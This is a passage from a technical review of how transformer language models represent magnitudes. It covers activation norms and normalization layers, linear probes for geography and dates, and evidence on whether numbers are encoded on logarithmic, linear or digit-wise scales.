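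These tokens can distort a study of raw projections. If the first token has a norm of 3,600 and a cosine of 0.1 with the warmth direction, its projection is 360. An ordinary token with a norm of 400 and the same cosine has a projection of 40, although normalization gives both tokens the same projection in the next sublayer's input. An average of raw projections over a text could therefore depend mostly on the first token, whether or not the text has anything to do with warmth. Later layers would also have less effect on the direction of such a long vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of norm 400 turns the ordinary token by 45 degrees and the first token by about 6.

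The large norm seems to contribute to "attention sinks", where attention goes to the first token regardless of its content. In the original model, the first token received at least 30% of the attention in 55% of attention heads (the units that make up an attention sublayer). In the model without LayerNorm, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500, but the share of such heads fell only to 45%, so most of the pattern doesn't depend on the large norm.

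### Models without LayerNorm

Replacing the divisor with a constant preserves differences in norm in the input to every sublayer, since doubling an activation then doubles the input. If a model's computation depended heavily on removing the norm, this change should do lasting damage. When Heimersheim tried it on GPT-2 Small, changing all the layers at once broke the model irreparably, but changing them one at a time worked, with further training along the way on about 500 million tokens.

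The best version without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on web text similar to GPT-2's training data, compared with 2.966 for a model that received the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. A difference of 0.05 means that the model gives the correct token about 5% less probability on average. Heimersheim estimates that reducing the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would worsen performance by a similar amount.

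Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that discourages differences in activation length between tokens. The table gives losses on a version of the Pile that excludes sequences with tokens missing from the web text. The LayerNorm column gives the lower loss of two models, the original and one with the same amount of extra training.

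| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

More training didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so very few sequences caused almost all of the difference. Normalization seems to prevent extreme errors on unusual input, though it contributes little on ordinary text.

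The norm may still carry information in the original models. Heimersheim cites earlier work showing that the divisor varies little between ordinary tokens, so replacing each token's own divisor with a constant changes little for most tokens. The clearest changes appeared in the first token and the entropy neurons, where the models had made use of the norm. Both papers cover only GPT-2, which is much smaller than current models.

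The comparison also shows roughly how strongly components affect each other through the norm. Researchers often estimate an attention head's effect on the logits by holding the final divisor fixed. For GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of removing each head's output from the final activation. The average error was 49% of the average effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as the mathematics requires. So in an ordinary model, changing one projection also rescales the readings of all the others, and this effect can be large.

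### Models with a fixed norm

The transformer in *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) has no LayerNorm or RMSNorm layers. After each sublayer, it moves the residual stream activation part of the way toward the sublayer's output and rescales the result to length 1. The length is the same for every token at every layer, so it can't carry any information.

nGPT models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters matched the loss of ordinary transformers using about 4 times fewer training tokens when the training texts were 1,000 tokens long, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. Each training step took longer, by 80% at 4,000 tokens, so training at that length was five or six times faster rather than ten.

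The advantage was smaller in later work at larger scale. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) trained six models with up to 30 billion parameters, in which transformer layers alternate with layers of another type. The fixed-norm versions had a validation loss 2.6 to 3.4% lower than the ordinary ones, and the largest needed about half as many tokens to reach the same loss. They also changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, so the fixed norm may not account for all of the improvement. Still, neither paper found that fixing the norm made a model worse.

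Sizes still matter elsewhere in nGPT. The model learns scaling factors at several points, which Loshchilov and colleagues say seem to "compensate for the removal of magnitude information". For example, it multiplies the output logits by learned factors, because each logit is otherwise a cosine between −1 and 1. Without that scaling, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token with a logit of 1 would get a probability of only about 0.015%, even if every other token had a logit of −1.

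The scaling factors stay the same for every text after training, so they can't make the model more confident in one prediction than another. Differences in confidence must come from the angles between the activation and the vectors for the possible next tokens. Using a single learned factor for the whole vocabulary and fixing the other scaling factors reduced accuracy only slightly.

When every activation has length 1, the squares of its projections on perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1. A projection of 0.9 on one concept's direction therefore leaves at most 0.44 for all perpendicular directions combined. A projection that encodes a scalar value can't grow without limit either, so the network has to compress the value's range or store it as a ratio of projections. The same limit applies to sublayers in an ordinary transformer whenever a normalization layer rescales their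 input. The performance of nGPT suggests that relative sizes in the residual stream are enough for language modeling, at least in models with up to 30 billion parameters.

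## Reading places and dates with linear probes

A network with normalization can still store a latitude or a year in the relative sizes of its projections. Most of the evidence that language models do this comes from or builds on a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark. They ran tens of thousands of names through three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six smaller Pythia models. At every layer, they saved the residual stream activation of the name's last token and fitted a probe to predict the location or date of the thing named.

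### Six datasets

The probes use ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For latitude, it chooses a weight vector w and a constant c that minimize

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − c)² + λ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the activation for name i, yᵢ is the true latitude, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The predicted latitude is the projection onto the probe's direction, multiplied by ‖w‖, plus c. A good fit therefore means that one fixed conversion turns projections into degrees, as the scalar-value reading requires. Longitude gets a direction of its own.

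The table gives R² on names outside the probe's training data, using Llama-2-70B activations from 60% of the way through the layers. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with 256 neurons.

| Dataset | Names | Label | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
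| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950–2020 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010–2020 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe raised R² by at most 0.015 over the linear probe and did worse on three of the six datasets, so the linear probe captures nearly everything that the nonlinear one does. R² rose through the first half of the layers, then leveled off. It was higher in larger models and in Llama-2 than in Pythia, probably because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² considerably.

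### Country labels or coordinates

A probe that fits well could still be assembling latitudes from country labels, an objection Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. Suppose a network has perpendicular yes-or-no features for Norway, Italy and Kenya, and each place activates its own country's feature with a value of 1. The three countries are equally far apart in activation space, and none lies between the other two. But a probe with weights of 60, 42 and 0 on these features puts Norwegian places at 60° north, Italian places at 42° north and Kenyan places on the equator. It gives Oslo and Tromsø the same latitude, though Tromsø is almost 10 degrees farther north.

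Leaving Norway out of the training data can reveal such a probe. If it is trained with a very small penalty on equal numbers of Italian and Kenyan places, its prediction for Norway depends on what the network stores.

| What the network stores | Predicted latitude for Norway |
|---|---|
| Country features only | 21° |
| Country features and a "Europe" feature | 28° |
| A latitude coordinate | 60° |

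If the network has only country features, the Norway feature is never active in training, so its weight stays at zero and the probe predicts the training average for Norway. If Norway and Italy share a "Europe" feature, part of Italy's latitude is fitted by the weight on that feature, so the prediction for Norway is north of the average but still much too far south. If the network stores latitude itself, Italy and Kenya are enough to determine the conversion to degrees, and the probe predicts Norway's latitude correctly.

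### Leaving out countries, centuries and types

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test by holding out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They measured proximity error, which is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the prediction for the right name. A perfect probe scores 0 and chance is 0.5. These are the averages for Llama-2-70B:

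| Dataset | Block in training data | Block held out |
|---|---|---|
| World places (country) | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places (state) | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places (borough) | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (century) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (decade) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines (year) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe tended to place held-out countries in the right direction from the average of the training data, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark explain this by proposing that the network has its own coordinates and the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. If the network's map stretches Europe and squeezes the Pacific, for example, a conversion fitted to other regions can get the direction right and the distance wrong. But the "Europe" feature in the example above produces the same pattern, so Gurnee and Tegmark call their result weak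 evidence and accept that a hierarchy of membership features could explain it.

Probes for dates did much better on this test, but it was also easier for them, because a held-out century usually has training data on both sides and the probe only has to interpolate. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the test harder by holding out whole continents and, after dividing historical figures into fifths by year of death, holding out each fifth. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average location every time. For year of death, it fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle fifths, but 509 years for people who died by 1150 and 337 for those who died after 1814. If one fixed conversion turned projections into degrees or years across the whole range, the probes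 would extrapolate much better. The results fit either a coordinate whose scale changes across its range or a set of overlapping regional and period features.

A latitude probe could also be adding up separate directions for different types of place, such as cities and lakes. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one type at a time. The 70B model's proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures, so different types seem to share a direction. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation remained high, which suggests that the probe ordered the held-out works correctly but shifted their dates. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the uneven spread of the types over time.

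### Order within a country or century

Knowing only which country a place is in can produce a very high R². Barenholtz predicted each place's coordinates from the average for its true country and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes on language models. Predicting each historical figure's year of death from the average for the correct century gave an R² of almost 1.

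A more informative measure is how well a probe orders places within the same country, where country features alone would give a correlation of zero. For Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz found correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. These figures probably understate what the activations contain, because the probe mostly had to fit differences between countries. When Barenholtz removed everything a linear formula could predict from the country label and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

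The same removal cut R² to 0.01 or less, but it would do this to a genuine coordinate too, because subtracting each country's average activation also removes the country's average latitude. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, and a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of that, or 1.2% of the total. The drop in R² therefore doesn't distinguish the membership account from a genuine coordinate. The correlations within countries are evidence against country features alone, but features for provinces or regions could still explain them.

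For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was only 0.12, and 0.13 after the removal, so the projection encodes roughly the century of death and little more. Probes can recover finer differences in other datasets. On Llama-2-70B, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes reached an R² of 0.885 for songs, films and books from a 70-year span, 0.746 for headlines from a single decade, and 0.864 for places within the US. Barenholtz didn't reanalyze these datasets. Country and century features can't account for these results, though state or decade features might account for part of them.

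### Information in the names and in word statistics

Some of the R² comes from the spelling of place names. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted coordinates from counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the names, without a language model, and reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places. The Llama-2 probes close 63 to 77% of the gap between those baselines and a perfect score, so spelling explains much of the raw R² but not all of it. For New York City, where many names contain a borough or number that reveals the location, the baseline was 0.33 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The probe scored 0.22 on the 7B model and 0.36 on the 70B model, so neither score is evidence that the model has a map of the city.

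Barenholtz compared the probes with static word vectors, which are computed from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text and don't change with context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which already distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. For year of death they reached 0.80, about the same as Llama-2-7B. The median error for places was much lower with Llama-2-7B, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km.

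Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding doesn't show whether a network represents the world or only associations between words. This is a fair objection to claims about "world models", but it concerns where the information comes from rather than how the network stores it. Word associations can themselves produce coordinates. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word vectors for places or dates that appear together in text at a rate that depends only on the distance between them. They proved that the principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most, are waves over the map or timeline. The leading components vary slowly from one end to the other, and later ones oscillate faster. The proofs cover simple word-vector models and mostly assume even spacing, but the researchers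 found similar patterns in language models.

### Why order appears before spacing

These waves help explain why rank correlation rose faster than R² as Gurnee and Tegmark added principal components to their probes. On a timeline from −1 to 1, the slow wave sin(πx/2) has the values 0, 0.38, 0.71, 0.92 and 1 at times 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The times stay in the correct order, but equal steps in time become smaller and smaller steps in the projection. Adding faster waves makes the spacing more even. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error that eventually halves when the number of components doubles for a timeline, or quadruples for a map.

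The waves can't be the whole explanation, because the single slow wave in this example already has an R² of about 0.99 with evenly spaced dates. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the first several components mainly separated types of things, such as cities from landmarks, so an accurate fit needs more components. The network's scale may also be uneven in ways that a simple wave doesn't capture. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) allows for this by fitting smooth functions of the date or location to Llama-2-7B's activations, which lets years lie along a curve.

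### Replications in other models

The basic finding extends beyond Llama-2. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports R² values of about 0.43 to 0.68 for the latitude and longitude of held-out cities across 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. R² fell to almost zero with shuffled labels, so the probes don't succeed merely because they have many weights. However, a network with only country features would also pass this check.

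*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, so country labels can't explain its results. A linear probe on the model's feature directions for street intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988. The same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture reached 0.534 and 0.474, so much of the trained model's score doesn't depend on training. The paper presents separate evidence that the model uses spatial information about the goal, but it doesn't show that the model uses these coordinates to choose its route.

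### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs that Llama-2 uses place and date information by searching for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some that track location or date across every type of entity in a dataset. These neurons are evidence against the idea that the geometry exists only in the probe, because their weights come from next-token training, not from labeled coordinates. But the researchers selected the best matches from a very large number of neurons, and a neuron could also be adding up country features.

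They then intervened on one time neuron in Llama-2-7B, whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompt named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token would complete the year. For each of three works, setting the neuron's activation to different values changed the predicted decade, so the neuron can influence the predicted date, at least when a researcher sets its activation artificially.

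Gurnee and Tegmark also set each of two space neurons and two time neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten tokens whose prediction suffered most in each case. Zeroing one space neuron did the most harm in descriptions of towns' climates, where it cut the probability of the correct token to as little as an eighth of its original value. Zeroing the other did the most harm in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in Europe". For the time neuron from the previous experiment, only two of the ten tokens belonged to dates, and most of the rest came from song and album titles, so the neuron may do more than store a year. These lists show the largest effects, not typical ones, and the researchers didn't try to change the location that the model represents for a place.

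### Moving a city on the map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing the activations that a probe reads also changes a model's answers. They gave the small model GPT-Neo the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". In layer 12, they changed the activation of the name's last token in 80 small steps to move a probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates or farther away. Moving the prediction closer raised the accuracy of the model's answers by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

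Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates couldn't help much. Moving away could do damage even if the model doesn't use latitude, because a large enough push can take an activation outside the range the later layers normally receive. A better test is to move the activation toward a particular wrong place and see whether the model names the country there. In a related experiment, the researchers moved Tokyo's activation toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires and passed the result to a classifier trained to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores of South American countries rose and those of Asian countries fell, but the classifier's answer didn't change.

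*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects to scoring these interventions by whether the answers are true. If a model places a city in the wrong country, a successful intervention on the model's own map might preserve the mistake. The paper also points out that Chen and colleagues tested only the match with real geography, not with other possible spatial layouts.

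Models' answers suggest that they sometimes use the positions of countries to infer the direction from one city to another. Some of the direction questions in *GPSBench* (2026) were designed to catch this. Accuracy on those questions was 70%, and supplying the cities' coordinates in the prompt raised it to 100%. The whole set had only 22 questions, and a model might store coordinates without retrieving them for this task.

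The evidence that models use stored positions or dates is clearer outside geography. Heinzerling and Inui changed the birth years that models gave by shifting activations along a direction. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) moves an object's activation within a three-dimensional subspace and tests whether the model's answer about where the object is in a briefly described scene changes to match. For "above", "below" and "left", the answer matched the new position in all 100 trials each. By contrast, the Tokyo experiment moved the scores in the right direction but never produced the answer "Argentina".

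## Reading numbers: linear, logarithmic or digit by digit

A model has to learn Oslo's latitude from text about Oslo, but a number such as 371 appears in the text itself. A network could store it as a quantity, as the digits 3, 7 and 1, or as both. Published studies seem to disagree about which of these language models do, and about whether equal steps along a number direction stand for equal amounts. The accounts differ in which numbers they put close together:

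| Pair | Difference | Difference in log₂ | Digits to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 500 and 550 | 50 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 500 and 1000 | 500 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 299 and 300 | 1 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 200 and 900 | 700 | 2.17 | 1 |

On a linear scale, the step from 500 to 1000 is 50 times as long as the step from 10 to 20. On a logarithmic scale the two steps are equal, because both double the number. If a network stores only the separate digits, 299 and 300 are far apart because all three digits differ, while 200 and 900 are close because only one does.

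### A linear probe for the logarithm

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted ridge regressions to the activations of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B on addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. In every experiment, the probes predicted log₂ of each number, because the raw values cover too wide a range for a stable regression. "Linearly" in the title describes how the probe reads the activation and doesn't mean that the numbers are evenly spaced, though later papers cite the result as evidence for a linear number scale.

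The linear probe's R² was very high at every layer, and a nonlinear probe had no clear advantage. Yet at every layer, the linear probe's predictions were within 1% of the true number less than half the time. Both results are possible because the numbers span nine orders of magnitude. If the numbers are spread evenly over the nine digit lengths, an R² of 0.999 still allows a typical error of about 20%, and a probe that captured only the number of digits would reach about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions for numbers of the same length fall into horizontal bands, but in the middle layers they follow the value much more closely.

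The researchers also ran 5678 + 1234 through Mistral-7B, which has one token per digit, and replaced the layer-8 activation of one digit with the activation from a run on 9999 + 1234. Replacing the 5 changed the answer from 6912 to 10912, as if the first number were 9678. Replacing the 6 changed it to 7212, as if the first number were 5978. Each replacement had the effect of changing only one digit of the first number, even though a probe can read from the same activation the number formed by all the digits up to that point.

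In a second intervention, they added 2 units of the probe's direction for the answer to the activations in several consecutive layers. At best, 73% of the answers became larger. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the experiment shows that numbers are ordered along the direction but provides little evidence about how they are spaced.

### Equal steps or equal ratios

A linear probe that predicts the raw number can fit well even when the projection follows a logarithmic scale. Suppose the projection equals log₂ of the number. The scale is almost straight between 500 and 550, so a line through those two points estimates 525 as 525.6. It curves sharply between 10 and 1000, where a line through the endpoints estimates 100 as 505. A study with a narrow range of numbers could therefore find an excellent linear fit to a logarithmic scale. Even over all integers from 1 to 1000, the best straight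 line has an R² of about 0.76.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing of numbers along an activation direction without fitting a probe to their values. They had six models repeat numbers from clusters near successive powers of ten, and projected the activations onto the first principal component. They estimated β, the factor by which the gap between neighboring clusters grows at each step. β is 10 on a linear scale, where each gap is ten times the last, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal.

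β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, much closer to logarithmic than to linear. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the projection hardly kept the numbers in order (a Spearman correlation of 0.41), so its spacing means little. Length may also explain part of the result. With strings of random letters of roughly matching lengths, Pythia-2.8B had almost the same β as with numbers, 0.53 compared with 0.54, and a rank correlation of 0.89. In Llama-2-7B, letters lined up much less well than numbers, at 0.45 compared with 0.97.

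The spacing also depended on how the researchers chose the direction. With a supervised method, which looks for the direction most closely related to the numbers' values, β rose in all six models, to between 1.15 and 14.87. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that the supervised method distorts the network's own spacing. But later layers may read a direction other than the first principal component, so the spacing along that component isn't necessarily the network's own either. If the activations for successive numbers curve through many dimensions, their spacing can look logarithmic along one direction and nearly linear along another.

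### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 8% of the time if the hundreds digit differed, 3% for the tens and 6% for the units. If the model compared magnitudes, a difference of 100 or more should have been the easiest to detect.

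A separate probe for each digit of the number maps the activation to a point on a circle, where digit t sits at 36t degrees, so 9 is next to 0. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. The Llama result is more surprising because that model has a single token for each integer up to 999. In other bases, the same method was rarely right more than 20% of the time, although base 5 did better.

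A probe that read the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. Its positions are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for a base-10 digit, so a little noise ruins the reading. This probe can't recover the exact magnitude, but the activations could still encode a rough one. The poor results for bases such as 9 and 11 are better evidence for decimal digits, since their positions are about as far apart as those in base 10.

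When a network represents each digit as a point on a circle, the size of a projection doesn't measure intensity. On the direction that points toward 0, the digit 5 projects at −1, and 1 and 9 both project at 0.81, so the network must also read the perpendicular direction to identify the digit. A linear probe could still make the circles look like a rough number line. If a network stored only three noiseless digit circles, a linear fit would predict the numbers from 0 to 999 with an R² of 0.63.

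Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, and about half the answers were close to it. A comparable edit along a linear direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the many near misses and failures suggest that the model also stores the number in another form, or that some of the information had already moved to later tokens.

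### Waves and helices

On a digit circle, the two coordinates of the units digit rise and fall as waves with a period of 10 as numbers increase. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for waves of many periods in the input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. They tried four probes, based on the number itself, its logarithm, its binary digits and a set of waves. They counted a reading as correct only if it exactly matched an unseen integer between 0 and 999.

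The wave probe was the most accurate, and in most of the models it was nearly always right. So when a number has its own token, the vector contains the exact value, and linear probes are imprecise because they fail to extract it. In Llama 3 1B, the wave probe misread only the tokens 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted those four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

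One model, OLMo 2 32B, didn't fit the pattern. It showed little sign of waves but got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so accurate arithmetic doesn't require waves. In a follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) call the wave structure "almost perfectly universal", but they excluded models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B.

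The follow-up traces numbers through all the layers of six models, in sentences about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. The wave probes were over 90% accurate in most cases and did worst in the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences. Most of the other studies here used artificial prompts, so their results may not carry over to ordinary text.

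Štefánik and colleagues then took multiplications and divisions that a model had got wrong, and blended its activations with a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer. At the best layer and blending strength, this corrected 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The experiment shows that later layers can use the wave code. It doesn't show how the model calculates, because the vector already contained the answer.

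*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalized helix, which combines a linear component with circles of several periods. As a number grows, its activation moves along the linear direction while turning around each circle. The paper proposes that the models add numbers by combining their angles on these circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, the digit 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, or the digit 5. This gives the last digit of 15, and the models need the circles with longer periods and the linear component to get the rest.

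A network could add with the linear component alone, but noise would make its answers inaccurate. The paper has preliminary evidence that the language model GPT-J would be considerably worse at addition using only that component. Levy and Geva make the same argument for digits. On a number line, a 1% error turns 120 into 121, whereas a digit that shifts slightly around its circle is still closest to its correct position.

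### Similar values and similar strings

Digits can also interfere with a model's judgment of size. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 1000. The other, edit distance, counts how many digits you have to change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other.

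The ratio measure alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, the edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. Replacing the ratio measure with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57%. Labeling the numbers as integers in the prompt shifted the ratings toward value, and labeling them as strings shifted the ratings toward spelling, but both influences remained in each case. These results concern the answers. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to read the ratio-based distance between two numbers. Its output correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with the edit distance.

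The mixture can cause mistakes. In one problem, models had to replace a test tube of 785 parts per million with the closer of two others, 685 or 791. The right answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On three-digit problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. With five digits, Llama's error rate rose to 47%.

### One value in two notations

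If a projection encodes a quantity, it should have the same value however the number is written. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this with pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each number from the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations had an R² above 0.998 on new numbers in each notation, with a median error of 2.3%.

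The probe may have assembled the single scale that this result seems to show for both notations, as a latitude probe could assemble latitude from country features. If a network stored the logarithm of ordinary decimals along one direction and that of numbers in scientific notation along a perpendicular one, a probe trained on both could still read every number correctly. A probe trained on only one notation would then have an R² of zero at best on the other. If the two notations shared one direction and nothing else varied with size, a probe trained on one would transfer perfectly to the other.

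The actual result was in between. The probe trained on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Yuchi and colleagues point out that many directions fit a single notation equally well, and only some of them may work for the other. The drop could therefore occur even if the notations share a direction, although the high R² on mixed data doesn't establish that they do. On numbers in scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%. The researchers suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces.

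When asked which of two numbers was larger, the same models answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A linear classifier on their activations was right 93.5 to 98.9% of the time. It also did better than comparing the two predicted logarithms, which was no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. So the activations seem to contain the result of the comparison as well as the sizes of the two numbers.

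The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers trained the classifiers on this task, while the models got a single example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever its size. Ordinary fine-tuning on the comparisons raised the average accuracy of the models' answers from 57 to 92%, and adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it to 95%. The models' activations contained the information, but before fine-tuning the models did not reliably use it in their answers. Larger models did better, with GPT-4.1 answering 94% of the comparisons correctly, although nobody outside OpenAI can probe its activations.

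### Weber's law

People can tell two weights apart only if they differ by at least a roughly constant percentage. A logarithmic internal scale with a fixed amount of noise would produce this regularity, which is known as Weber's law. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for it in language models. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

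Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both instruction-tuned, short sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a meter to 1000 kilometers. For each layer, Cacioli measured the distance between the whole activations for every pair of values, not between their projections onto a direction.

For all three kinds of quantity, the distances fitted differences in the logarithm better than plain differences in every layer of the upper half of both models. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation at the best layers was 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distance and 0.51 to 0.69 with linear distance. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, showed the same pattern with weaker correlations. Cacioli notes that other smooth compressive scales would give similar results, so the finding doesn't establish that a network stores the logarithm as a single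 number.

The paper is less convincing on digits. Logarithmic size explained 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances and the number of digits explained 8 to 15%, but counting digits doesn't test whether the network stores which digits they are. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the logarithmic and related scales fitted poorly. They fitted well, so Cacioli didn't run that test. Most of the numbers above 10 were also multiples of 10, so they were poorly suited to finding a wave in the units digit.

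The models' behavior only partly matched the logarithmic distances. On comparisons such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Cacioli estimates that Llama needs a difference of about 20%, which is within the human range, but the confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

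For durations and distances, both models were right 47 to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Cacioli treats this as evidence that a model can arrange quantities logarithmically without being able to compare them. But the questions mixed units, and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit, so the models may have failed to convert units. The registered plan called for repeating the test with a single unit in this situation, but Cacioli didn't do so. Mixing units also affects the distances between activations, since the words "second", "hour" and "day" already put many durations in order.

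Cacioli also moved activations along a magnitude direction to test whether this changed the models' comparisons. The registered version of this test failed because it used written digits, and both models already got more than 97% of those prompts right. An exploratory version used the harder phrases. At layer 5 of Llama, moving along the magnitude direction changed the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, 4.07 times as much as moving along random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the change was 0.011 along the magnitude direction and 0.009 along random directions, a ratio of 1.22.

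This suggests that the comparison depends on a different layer from the one with the clearest number scale. But the evidence is thin. Even the larger effect is under three percentage points. The probe that gave the direction had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it could fit perfectly in many ways, and it did fit perfectly at every layer. The first principal component also tracked the logarithm, with a correlation above 0.80, which makes the direction plausible but doesn't rule out other directions. In Mistral the ratios were 2.85 at layer 13 and 2.29 at layer 22, so the evidence for a contrast between early and late layers comes mostly from Llama. The later layers might also use size in a form that a push along a single direction doesn't change.

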